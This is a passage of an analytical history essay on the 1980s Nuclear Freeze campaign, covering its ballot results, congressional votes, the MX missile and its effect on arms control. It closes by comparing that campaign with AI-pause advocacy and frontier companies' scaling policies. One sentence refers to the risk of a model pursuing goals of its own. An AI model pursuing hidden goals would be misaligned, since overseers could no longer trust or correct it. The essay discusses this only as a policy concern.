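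The counts of state votes differ because Wisconsin voted on September 14, according to Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)*, while nine other states voted in November, for a total of ten that fall. Arizona was the only state to reject the Freeze, with 41 percent in favor.

Reconciling the local figures takes more guesswork. Jagoda names two defeats, in Stone County, Arkansas, and Mesa County, Colorado, while Matassa mentions defeats in two Arkansas counties. If Stone County was one of them, the Freeze lost in three localities, which matches the larger count. The total of 28 measures may come from an incomplete early tally. By every count, the Freeze won about nine in ten contests.

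Martin says that 18 million people voted on the question and that 60 percent said yes. That is nearly 11 million yes votes, close to the "over eleven million" that Roach and Tullos report. Support varied widely. Massachusetts approved the Freeze with 74 percent, and New Jersey with 66 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*. In Kearney, Nebraska, it got 50.4 percent.

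In California, Harold Willens had the organizers remove a passage from the proposal about spending the savings on social programs, because polls suggested that it might lose them almost 10 percent of the vote. The measure passed by 52.3 to 47.7 percent, according to UC Law SF's *Proposition Summary* (1982), so it might well have failed with the original wording.

The ballot measures required little of anyone. California's required the governor to write to officials in Washington, and Kearney's gave the city clerk a similar task. The Freeze was probably not the main reason its supporters gained seats in the House that fall. They claimed that the issue had brought them a net gain of 20 to 30 seats, but the Democrats gained 26 altogether, and unemployment was above 10 percent.

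### From a halt to "when and how"

The Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race had asked both countries to stop. The Kennedy-Hatfield resolution asked them to "pursue a complete halt" and to "decide when and how to achieve" a freeze. The softer wording made sense because Congress could not order the Soviet Union to stop and only the president could negotiate. But it meant that nothing would stop until the two governments agreed on terms and a date, so a member of Congress could support the resolution and keep voting for new missiles.

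The resolution also called for "special attention to destabilizing weapons" without naming any, so members who feared the Soviet SS-18 and those who feared the American MX could both vote for it.

By April 1982, 19 senators and 122 representatives had become sponsors, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Others wanted to show concern without endorsing a freeze. Senator Charles Mathias, a Maryland Republican, said he had turned down many constituents' requests to endorse the proposal because it did "not go far enough". Clement Zablocki, the Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a resolution that called only for START to begin.

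In June Zablocki's committee approved its own freeze resolution by 28 to 8. It made the freeze a goal of START and called for prompt approval of SALT II. Arms controllers who doubted that anyone could negotiate a freeze could support the resolution because it backed SALT II. In the Republican Senate, the Foreign Relations Committee approved a resolution that praised Reagan's START proposal and did not mention a freeze. A Judiciary subcommittee found that even this resolution exceeded Congress's constitutional powers.

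The House debated Zablocki's version on August 5. William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, offered a substitute that called for a freeze after reductions to equal levels, as the Jackson-Warner resolution did. Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590* (1982) records that the House adopted the substitute by 204 to 202. If one member had switched sides, the tie would have defeated it.

The House then passed the amended resolution by 273 to 125, with 69 more votes in favor than the substitute had received. Since at most 29 members had missed the earlier vote, at least 40 who had opposed postponing the freeze now voted for a resolution that postponed it, presumably because they wanted to be on record for arms control of some kind. Reagan said in a statement that day that the vote gave his negotiators "strong support" (Reagan Library 1982).

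### What the House passed in 1983

The newly elected House took up another freeze resolution in March 1983. Opponents tried to exempt Reagan's build-up from the freeze and to make the freeze only an option. NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* reported that members rejected both attempts but were then delayed by further amendments. The House passed the resolution on May 4, by 278 to 149.

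The resolution told negotiators to work toward "pursuing the objective of negotiating an immediate, mutual and verifiable freeze". This restored the word "immediate", but the resolution called only for negotiations toward a freeze and did not itself require a halt. The freeze also had to be consistent with "essential equivalence" between the two countries' forces. A member who thought the Soviet Union was ahead could therefore vote yes and later argue that the United States had to catch up first.

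Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983) summarizes the most important amendment, which said that nothing in the resolution would prevent the United States from modernizing and deploying its nuclear weapons until the two countries had ratified an agreement. In March the House had refused to exempt the new weapons from an eventual freeze, and in May it still left them subject to one but let them go ahead in the meantime. Members could therefore vote for both the Freeze and the MX. Another clause protected NATO's 1979 decision, so they could also support the Pershing IIs.

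Just before the final vote, opponents won a change that would end a freeze if reductions did not follow within a specified time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. The change, by Georgia Democrat Elliott Levitas, reassured members who agreed with Reagan that a freeze would leave Moscow with no reason to reduce its arsenal. But it also let either government end the freeze by refusing to agree on cuts.

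Some of the changes answered reasonable objections. Critics had complained that the Freeze left out air defenses and anti-submarine weapons, so the House added both. The critics then pointed out that this would have made a treaty harder to negotiate and verify.

Both sides claimed victory. Supporters noted that the freeze still came before the reductions. In a May 5 statement (Reagan Library, 1983), Reagan called an immediate freeze "fundamentally flawed" but found the Levitas amendment "especially welcome". Illinois Issues (1983) concluded that the resolution neither endorsed his policy nor completely repudiated it. Even the amended resolution fell seven votes short of the two-thirds the House would have needed to override a veto.

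### Voting for the Freeze and the MX

In December 1982 the House voted to cut $988 million for building the MX (The Christian Science Monitor, *On the MX, Congress follows public*). It reversed itself on May 24, 1983, less than three weeks after passing the Freeze, and approved money for the missile by 239 to 186 (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*, 1983). The Senate did the same the next day by 59 to 39 (Voteview, *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 114*, 1983).

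The two House majorities add up to 517 votes in a chamber of 435 members, so at least 82 members voted for both the Freeze and the MX.

The President's Commission on Strategic Forces had made this easier by pairing the MX with a small single-warhead missile. Albert Gore, who had sponsored the freeze resolution in 1982, voted for the MX as part of that bargain. Reagan thanked the House in a message that described the vote as part of an effort to reduce nuclear weapons (Reagan Library, 1983).

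Eighteen Republican senators were more guarded, writing to Reagan on May 26 that their support for testing the MX did not mean they agreed to deploy 100 of the missiles. According to press clippings in the Reagan Library (1983), they expected him to revise his arms control position, develop the smaller missile and accept a plan for gradual cuts. If all eighteen had voted no, the MX would have lost in the Senate.

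A member who voted for both the freeze and the MX could argue that Moscow would be more willing to accept a freeze if it faced the new missile. The resolution's wording allowed for this argument, but the campaign could not accept it, because Forsberg wanted a freeze mainly to stop missiles like the MX. She told the American Archive of Public Broadcasting that the MX vote "just tore up the freeze movement". Activists concluded that the House had supported them in words only.

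Opposition to the MX missile grew that summer. On July 20 the House voted only 220 to 207 against removing the money to produce it, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 248* (1983). But Les AuCoin, an Oregon Democrat and Freeze sponsor, had warned in May that no strategic weapon had ever been permanently cancelled after reaching this stage of funding. Southern Changes' *Southerners in Congress Save the MX* (1984) cited his warning a year later, after two more House votes had moved the missile into production.

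### The build-down

William Cohen, a Maine Republican and one of the leaders of the eighteen senators, had meanwhile offered his colleagues an alternative called the "build-down", under which a country could deploy a new warhead only if it retired two old ones. To deploy 100 MXs with ten warheads each, for example, the United States would have had to retire 2,000 older warheads. Its strategic total would have fallen from about 9,400 to 8,400.

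The build-down appealed to senators who found Reagan's START proposal one-sided but did not want to stop modernization. They could vote for the MX and still promise fewer warheads, which a freeze alone would not have produced. The freeze campaign thought the build-down had the same fault as SALT, since each country could retire its oldest warheads and keep adding more accurate ones.

In September 1983 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee failed to reach a majority for either the Freeze or the build-down and sent both to the floor. Kennedy then offered the Freeze as an amendment to a bill raising the federal debt ceiling. Its supporters did not expect to win, but they wanted every senator on record before the election year. On October 31 the Senate voted 58 to 40 to table the amendment, setting it aside without a direct vote. The 40 senators opposed to tabling were about twice the number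 who had sponsored the resolution in the spring of 1982.

The build-down's sponsors then offered their own amendment, so that senators who had just voted against the Freeze could vote for an alternative. Reagan had already added a more complicated version to the American position at START, which made a simple yes or no vote difficult. The Senate voted 84 to 13 not to table the build-down, on the condition that its sponsors then withdraw it. Most senators could tell voters they had supported an arms control proposal, although the Senate had adopted nothing.

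### Asking Congress to cut the money

By November 1983 more than 370 city councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures had endorsed the Freeze, but no weapons program had stopped. In December more than 500 delegates met for the campaign's fourth national conference. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*, they decided to demand that Congress cut funding for nuclear testing and deployment, rather than continue just asking the president to negotiate. They also set up a political action committee to help elect sympathetic candidates.

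The new plan covered ballistic missiles still in development, so members of Congress could no longer both support the Freeze and vote for the MX missile. According to the National Academies, this split the Freeze's supporters in Congress and reduced their number.

The members who left had not been helping the campaign to stop the MX, so the loss was smaller than it looks from the numbers. But the campaign could no longer count on a House majority, even a symbolic one. By the spring of 1984 the Freeze was only one of several arms control proposals in Congress.

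### The 1984 election

The Democratic platform of 1984 came surprisingly close to the campaign's new plan. Under the platform, a Democratic president would begin temporary moratoria on January 20, 1985, and maintain them as long as the Soviets did the same. The moratoria would cover underground nuclear tests, antisatellite tests, weapons in space, new strategic ballistic missiles, and the deployment of nuclear cruise missiles at sea. They were to lead promptly to negotiations on a comprehensive freeze. Walter Mondale, the presidential candidate, had long supported a freeze and said he would follow the platform.

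In November Reagan won 49 states, including all nine that had approved a freeze in 1982. After the 1982 vote, Doug Barber, the Oregon organizer, had told Matassa that the areas most strongly for the Freeze had also voted strongly for Reagan in 1980, offering this as evidence that a vote for the Freeze was not a rejection of Reagan. The overlap also suggests that many Freeze supporters did not base their presidential vote on the issue.

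### Why the campaign faded

Forsberg blamed the Democratic Party more than the movement. She said in 1987 that the party's leaders had kept following the advice of traditional arms control experts, who considered a freeze unworkable and wanted to continue modernizing nuclear weapons. In her view, this left no deep disagreement between the leading Democratic candidates and Reagan, so the movement's huge support had no outlet in the election.

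The MX votes support part of her complaint. The Democrats had a large majority in the House, so the missile needed at least 70 of their votes to pass in May 1983. But expert advice was only one possible reason for those votes. Southern members backed the MX more strongly than members from any other region, and the South had many military bases and contractors.

Her complaint is also weakened by a platform that promised to stop testing new missiles on a president's first day in office. She was more convincing when she said that the party never made the issue central to the presidential race. Even if it had, Reagan would have been hard to beat in a year when the economy grew faster than it had in three decades.

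Martin, in his Macmillan chapter, gives more weight to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defense plan that Reagan announced in March 1983. It let Reagan say that he too wanted to free people from nuclear weapons. The House still passed the Freeze six weeks later, and the polls hardly moved that year, so the plan did not cause support to collapse suddenly. It may have weakened support more slowly, by giving worried voters a reason to trust the president. Forsberg agreed that the plan had "somewhat pacified" the movement.

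Martin also thinks the campaign suffered from having no militant wing to press politicians for more than symbolic votes. The European movement had one. From 1981, women camped outside the Greenham Common air base in England and repeatedly tried to block the arrival of American cruise missiles, but the missiles still arrived in November 1983.

Wittner points to Reagan's re-election and a rapid drop in press coverage after 1983 as causes of the campaign's troubles. The drop was probably also a result of those troubles, because there was less to report after the Senate vote.

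All of these explanations are consistent with people still supporting the Freeze, and the polls of 1982 and 1983 suggest that they did. Movement leaders described public support as "a mile wide and an inch deep". Supporters had signed a petition, voted yes and seen the House pass a resolution, which was much the kind of absorption that radicals had warned about. The remaining work was to oppose particular weapons and members of Congress year after year, which most people who voted for the Freeze had never agreed to do. In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, and the combined organization became Peace Action.

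## Whether the campaign changed nuclear policy

When the Freeze campaign merged with SANE in 1987, no government had signed a freeze. But that December Reagan signed the INF treaty, which abolished a class of missiles, and in 1992 the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons. Historians and political scientists still disagree about how much the campaign contributed to either.

Wittner makes the boldest claim for the campaign, arguing that by the early 1990s it and its allies had achieved their objectives because both superpowers had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. This is too generous, since the US Navy kept putting Trident II missiles on its submarines through the 1990s, and Forsberg had proposed the Freeze largely to prevent weapons of that kind. At the other extreme, Paul Lettow, and Martin and Annelise Anderson, portray Reagan as pursuing the abolition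 of nuclear weapons on his own initiative. Maar complains that such accounts neglect domestic politics and the fact that Reagan's build-up created the movement.

### What the evidence can show

Presidents rarely admit that protesters changed their minds, so the political scientist Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, thinks that memoirs and interviews with officials reveal little about a movement's influence. He looks instead for changes in military doctrine, spending, weapons programs, arms talks and presidential language that would be hard to explain without the movement.

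Meyer's account of why movements grow makes it hard to judge whether the freeze campaign changed nuclear policy. He thinks movements grow when a government departs sharply from established policy and shuts out its critics, and shrink when policy moves back. But an unusually hard line might soften anyway, because allies, Congress and career officials all push against it. A movement that appears when policy is at its most extreme could then seem to have changed it, even if the movement had little effect.

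Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser in 1983, told Wittner in a 1999 interview that the White House had seen the Freeze as a threat to congressional support for new weapons, and possibly to Reagan's re-election. David Gergen recalled that his colleagues widely saw it as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program." Meyer's warning applies less to these two men, since neither was claiming credit for a change of policy.

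Maar worked from White House memos. *The SDI* (Santese 2023) also draws on them, as well as on the campaign's own archives. Memos are better evidence than recollections because officials wrote them while they were dealing with the problem. They show that officials feared the campaign and planned a response, but they can't show what Reagan would have done without it.

In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf compared the Eisenhower, Nixon and Reagan administrations to see whether protest had helped bring them into arms talks. A pattern across three presidents is less likely to be a coincidence than a link seen under only one, though three is still a small number. Knopf was also asking whether governments negotiated, which is separate from what they agreed to.

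J. Michael Hogan, who studies political rhetoric, was much more skeptical. In *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign* (1994), he examined the movement's speeches, publicity and polls, and concluded that its support was shallow and owed a lot to television and emotional appeals. If he was right, the campaign had less power over elections than its poll numbers suggested. But politicians respond to the support they think a movement has, and in 1982 the White House thought the Freeze had a great deal of support.

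### The opening of START

Reagan did not get the idea of strategic arms talks from the Freeze. He announced the talks in November 1981, four months before Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their freeze resolution. He put off setting a date after the Polish government imposed martial law in December.

The campaign probably affected the timing of Reagan's START proposal. In the spring of 1982 William Clark, the national security adviser, helped set up an interdepartmental group to work against the Freeze. Its members wanted to keep worried people from becoming activists, so they advised that Reagan quickly show that he shared the public's fear and was acting on it. Santese argues that he followed this advice when he announced the proposal at Eureka College on May 9. The administration nevertheless wanted the decision to look like "a normal incident in the process of Government", a phrase she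 quotes from a March memo from the arms control agency to Clark.

Santese thinks Reagan was addressing three audiences. Nearly half of Americans told pollsters that he had not done enough to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Congress was considering many arms control resolutions. Before accepting new American missiles, NATO governments, which faced protests of their own, needed to show voters that Washington was willing to negotiate. She concludes that Reagan was "in some ways forced" to make an offer before finishing the build-up he considered a precondition for talks.

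The NATO governments would have pressed Reagan for talks even without the Freeze campaign. The memos are therefore evidence, at most, that the campaign helped bring forward talks that would probably have opened anyway.

The freeze campaign had much less effect on the terms the United States offered than on its decision to open talks. The offer demanded the most from the Soviets in the areas where they were strongest. A president could satisfy most worried voters by opening talks, because few of them could judge whether Moscow might accept his proposal.

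Members of Congress could judge the administration's position in arms talks, and they could trade votes to fund the MX missile for a better one. In *Peace Movements and Policy*, Cortright (2024) counts the bargain that Albert Gore, William Cohen and others struck over the MX as an effect of grassroots pressure against the missile. Disarmament groups, including SANE, which Cortright ran, had wanted to stop the MX, but their pressure helped the members who supported it win this trade.

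The better negotiating position achieved little at first. When the first American missiles arrived in Europe in late 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks on medium-range weapons and refused to set a date for resuming START. Negotiations did not begin again until March 1985.

### The missile defense speech

On March 23, 1983, Reagan ended a televised speech on defense by asking American scientists to find a way to intercept ballistic missiles in flight and so make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The proposal surprised some of his own staff. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which journalists called Star Wars.

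The House had opened its debate on the Freeze one week earlier, and a vote on the MX was due in May. The journalist Frances FitzGerald argued in *Way Out There in the Blue* (2000) that the speech was mainly for a domestic audience, and that Reagan hoped to recover his popularity, get his weapons through Congress, and win over at least part of the antinuclear movement. Santese agrees, pointing out that only two weeks after calling the Soviet Union an evil empire, Reagan was talking about freeing the world from the threat of nuclear war, much as his advisers had recommended the year before.

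This is a reasonable inference from the timing and language, but the memos Santese quotes are about adopting the movement's concerns, and none proposes missile defense as the way to do it. Reagan was also interested in missile defense before the Freeze began. Martin Anderson recalled accompanying him in 1979 to the North American air defense headquarters in Colorado, where Reagan was troubled to learn that the country could not stop even one incoming missile. In February 1983 the Joint Chiefs of Staff encouraged him to look at defenses. The campaign therefore probably did not give Reagan the idea, but it may well have influenced when he announced it and how he described it.

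The speech put the campaign's leaders in an awkward position. They argued that missile defense would break the 1972 treaty, start an arms race in space and ruin the chances of an agreement. But they found it hard to organize people against a research program, which had no missiles to block or bases to surround. In 1983 they added warnings about missile defense to some of their fact sheets but held no public events specifically about it.

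Maar argues that the speech let the White House "steal the momentum" of the Freeze, and that the campaign's own success led to its decline. Santese argues more cautiously that the speech took away some of the movement's ability to mobilize people. She notes that Gallup asked its last question about a freeze in September 1984 and afterward asked about missile defense. But Gallup may have dropped the question because the Senate had set the Freeze aside and the Freeze's best-known supporter was about to lose an election. Santese's version still fits the 1983 polls better than Maar's, since support for a freeze hardly changed that year.

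If the campaign did push Reagan toward his 1983 speech on missile defense, it helped create a program that later impeded disarmament. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons. They reached no agreement because Gorbachev wanted to confine missile defense research to the laboratory and Reagan refused.

### Reagan's change of tone

In January 1984 Reagan began to speak about the Soviet Union in a friendlier way. He gave a televised speech on the 16th about the two countries' common interests, and in his State of the Union address nine days later he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In September he called for better relations in a speech to the United Nations and received the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, at the White House. Cortright points out that this happened before Gorbachev came to power in March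 1985, so Gorbachev cannot explain the change.

Cortright associates Reagan's line about nuclear war with the 1984 address, but Wittner traces it to a radio talk of April 17, 1982. The earlier date is stronger evidence of the Freeze's influence, because Kennedy and Hatfield had introduced their resolution only five weeks before. In the same talk, Reagan told people who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you." But by the fall he was warning of foreign agents, and he gave the "evil empire" speech in March 1983. The 1984 change in tone needs more explanation because it lasted.

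One likely reason was the election ten months away. McFarlane's interview supports this, and it would mean the campaign had some influence, since it had done a lot to make voters care about the issue. Reagan's own explanation was that the United States had recovered its strength and could now negotiate safely.

The political scientist Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), thought Reagan had been frightened. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After* before its broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him depressed. The next month, a NATO exercise called Able Archer seems to have made some Soviet officials fear a real attack. The freeze movement may have played a small part in Reagan's fear, because Meyer regards the film as one of several that responded to public concern at the time.

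Wittner also quotes a remark Reagan made to Secretary of State George Shultz in the fall of 1983. "If things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue," Reagan said, perhaps he should go to see Andropov and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The wording suggests that Reagan was thinking about public pressure, but the proposal went far beyond anything that pressure required, and it alarmed Shultz. The remark gives some support to both Wittner and Lettow. Reagan may have wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for his own reasons and still have needed a political reason to bring it up that fall.

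### The INF treaty

The American proposal that became the INF treaty was a response to European politics. When Reagan offered the zero option in November 1981, the White House was still much more worried about European demonstrators than about American ones. According to Santese, officials expected Moscow to refuse and wanted it to take the blame. Forsberg told WGBH that Western leaders had openly said European voters would not accept the missiles unless there were also talks about removing them.

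The demonstrators had wanted much the same outcome. Cortright remembers their placards in London and Bonn against both the American cruise and Pershing missiles and the Soviet SS-20s. Soon after the treaty, he attended a conference of the West German Green Party and found the activists glum because they had failed to stop the deployment in 1983. He told them to take credit for the treaty.

None of this explains why the Soviet Union finally accepted the INF Treaty, which required it to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States to destroy 846. The disparity in deployed warheads was even greater, about four to one by Forsberg's estimate, partly because each Soviet SS-20 missile carried three.

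Wittner thinks Gorbachev accepted partly because Western peace movements had persuaded him. Gorbachev met their leaders often, including some from the Freeze, and told The Washington Post in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the conclusions of doctors, scientists and antiwar organizations. He had good reason to flatter Western readers, but Wittner reports that Gorbachev's advisers also described the movement as a powerful influence.

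Forsberg also attributed Gorbachev's actions to the Soviet economy's pressing need for relief from military spending and to his own view that nuclear weapons were dangerous and useless. The economic motive explains his general wish for better relations more easily than it explains this treaty. By her figures, strategic nuclear weapons took only about a quarter of the US military budget, and most of the rest went to conventional forces. If the Soviet budget was at all similar, giving up medium-range missiles would have saved little money by itself.

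In a 2020 thesis, Anthony Eames argues that Reagan and Shultz came to work with Gorbachev partly because of Margaret Thatcher's influence and partly because they had spent years competing with the antinuclear movement for public support. This summary of his argument comes from *Seismic Impact* (Reed 2024), a draft paper by a former member of Forsberg's staff.

In the WGBH interview, Forsberg gave two different accounts of what led to the treaty. At first she called it largely a response to the popular movements in America and Europe. Later, when the interviewer asked whether she would credit public pressure, she said, "Frankly I wouldn't." She now credited the movements with getting Reagan back to the bargaining table, and credited Gorbachev with accepting an offer that the West had expected him to refuse.

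Her second answer is more persuasive. Public pressure made it hard for Reagan to avoid talks, and once he had made his offer he could hardly withdraw it. But the American movement had little influence on the terms, and a freeze in 1982 would have left the SS-20s in place.

Meyer makes the larger claim that the return to arms control in the early 1980s gave Gorbachev the leverage to continue the reforms that ended the Cold War. The Freeze deserves credit for this only if it brought about the talks, the talks helped Gorbachev, and his reforms depended on that help. If each step had a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were, the chance of all three being true would be only about one in three.

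### The end of nuclear testing

The campaign's influence is easiest to trace in the end of American nuclear testing, because Congress imposed that change against the president's wishes.

After the House vote of 1983, activists turned to cutting off money, a strategy they called the "quick freeze," and gave priority to a test ban. In August 1985, on the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing. SANE and the Freeze campaign collected more than a million signatures in three months asking the United States to do the same, and activists delivered them to Gorbachev at the Geneva summit that November.

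In August 1986 the House voted 234 to 155 to stop paying for nuclear tests above one kiloton, as long as the Soviets also refrained from them. The Senate did not agree. The House passed the measure again in 1987 and 1988, and the Senate again did not agree. Activists formed a group called American Peace Test to obstruct the Nevada test site, where police arrested more than 13,000 people between 1985 and 1988, including Cortright.

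One of the strongest state groups, Oregon Peaceworks, also looked for a candidate. It helped persuade Mike Kopetski, a state legislator, to run for Congress, and took him to see the protests in Nevada. He lost narrowly in 1988 and won in 1990. The following year he introduced a bill for a twelve-month moratorium, which the House passed easily. The Senate shortened the moratorium to nine months but added an end to all American tests after 1996, unless another country tested. Senators passed this version 68 to 26 and attached it to a spending bill that contained $500 million for a particle accelerator in Texas, President Bush's home state. Bush objected to the moratorium but signed the bill on October 2, 1992, nine days after the last American test of the decade.

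The end of the Cold War is the obvious rival explanation. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test in 1990 and dissolved in December 1991, which greatly reduced the need for new warheads. This probably explains why the Senate agreed to a testing moratorium in 1992 after refusing for years. It does not explain why the moratorium became law over the objections of Bush, whose administration had announced an ambitious program of further tests the year before. Passing the moratorium required a bill, a sponsor and organized voters, and former Freeze activists had helped to supply all three.

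Peace groups had campaigned against testing since the 1950s, so the Freeze does not deserve all the credit for the testing moratorium. But the moratorium complicates Maar's claim, in his later book, that Reagan's re-election did the campaign "irreparable damage". Cortright replies that the wider movement won its most important victories after the election. Both can be right, because the national organization faltered while many of its local members kept working.

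Cortright's other main example is the MX missile. The Carter administration had planned to deploy 200, and Congress allowed 50. The clearest successes came from campaigns against one missile and one activity, although Forsberg had thought campaigns against single weapons were too small to motivate people. Her broader demand may still have been necessary. Lobbyists could influence Congress only because thousands of people in members' districts were ready to write and call, and the Freeze had recruited many of them.

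### Forsberg's second thoughts

Meyer thinks concessions usually weaken a movement because they make its simple demands seem less urgent. After the 1963 test ban treaty moved tests underground, the superpowers tested more often than before, with far less public opposition. Forsberg expected the same from START. She had heard someone from a weapons laboratory say that negotiators had proposed 50 percent cuts because they were big enough to quiet the public and small enough to keep every type of missile and bomber in production. She predicted that the military would demand more spending on new technology in return.

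She was also critical of her own campaign. She was deeply disappointed by how little it affected the 1984 election, and after long thought she concluded that it had taught people to want an end to the arms race without teaching them what caused it. In her view, the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons mainly to deter a conventional war in Europe by threatening to turn it into a nuclear one. Most Freeze supporters did not know this. When politicians told them that the country needed to keep its weapons and continue modernizing them, they had no answer, and many gave up.

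This criticism applies to the design of the Freeze as well as to its supporters, because Forsberg deliberately kept the demand simple. A campaign that tried to explain NATO strategy at every town meeting would surely have been smaller.

She still thought the effort had had a lasting effect. She counted 7,000 local peace groups by the late 1980s, up from 5,000 in 1986, and believed the public understood nuclear weapons much better than it had ten years earlier. She had turned her own attention to the tanks, aircraft and troops on both sides in Europe, which she thought the two alliances would have to cut before either would agree to keep only a few hundred nuclear weapons.

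## AI pause advocates and the defenders of scaling policies

Since 2023, people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have divided much as opponents of nuclear war did over the Freeze. Some want an AI pause, which would halt the development of more capable frontier models (models at or near the most capable yet built). Most proposals would have all major developers stop at once. Other people would let companies continue under scaling policies, which are the companies' own published rules on the safeguards they must have before they train or release more capable models.

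Both ideas reached the public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. More than 30,000 people signed, but the companies did not pause. In September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first scaling policy.

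Pause advocates soon charged that companies would use such policies to make the race look safe. Siméon Campos, who led the safety group SaferAI, objected even to the name "responsible scaling" because it presupposed that scaling would continue. Many defenders of the policies conceded much of the case for a pause. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea, wrote that October that a lasting and enforced global pause would reduce the risk further, but that scaling policies could get most of the benefit and would make regulation more likely. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote that he would have the whole world pause if it were up to him, but he was much less sure about a pause that only some developers observed.

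### How a scaling policy works

Anthropic's policy consisted of conditional promises. If a model exceeded a certain level of capability, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards, as it explained when it announced the policy's third version (Anthropic 2026). This meant it could decide in 2023 what it would do if its tests showed a particular danger, without knowing how dangerous the models of 2026 would be.

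Biological and chemical weapons are the best-developed example. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in effect since July, a model crosses the first threshold if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use such a weapon. For models that might do this, the company promises protections it calls ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"). These include classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. They also include measures to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic first put these protections in place in May 2025.

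Testing has turned out to be the hardest step. Claude now passes most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing such tests does not prove that the model could help an amateur build a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, developers have released more powerful models.

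Another threshold covers AI that automates AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if they had plausibly doubled the pace of progress. If developers ordinarily tripled both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a ninefold gain, doubling the pace would mean achieving two years' progress, an 81-fold gain, in one year. In July Anthropic added that the second test would not be met if AI was speeding up research dramatically while other factors slowed it by as much. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI to do its research without crossing the threshold.

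Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, adopted in April 2025, a model with "High" capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal group of safety leaders recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from spring 2025, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards the Critical level required.

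The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* works similarly. The company defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is nearing one. Before releasing a model that has reached a level, it reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For some levels of AI research ability, it also does this before using the model widely inside the company.

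### How the promises to stop changed

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that its original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the document as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate measures.

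The promise was never quite unconditional. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, found an escape clause in the earlier versions. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From the second version, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection.

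On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The old policy would also eventually have required some safeguards that no company could provide alone. A RAND study had found that protecting model weights against the most capable governments was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic now recommends such measures for the whole industry and separately lists the more modest ones it will take by itself.

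Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its close competitors can already make such an argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. The most likely situation falls outside both commitments, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and at least one of them may well be careless. In that case, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing but does not promise to.

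The other companies have also made their rules depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it might pause development if a model approached a dangerous level before safeguards were ready. By February 2025 it was also saying that its adoption of some measures could depend on whether others adopted them.

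The timing of Anthropic's change supports its critics. On February 10, Anthropic determined that its newest model did not cross the existing threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to show how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, Anthropic's rewritten policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

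But the same episode supports one of the company's reasons for the change. If admitting that a model is dangerous triggers a very expensive halt, the people who judge the model have a motive not to admit it. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and thought honesty was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that the company would set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to withhold from the public.

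### The case for a pause

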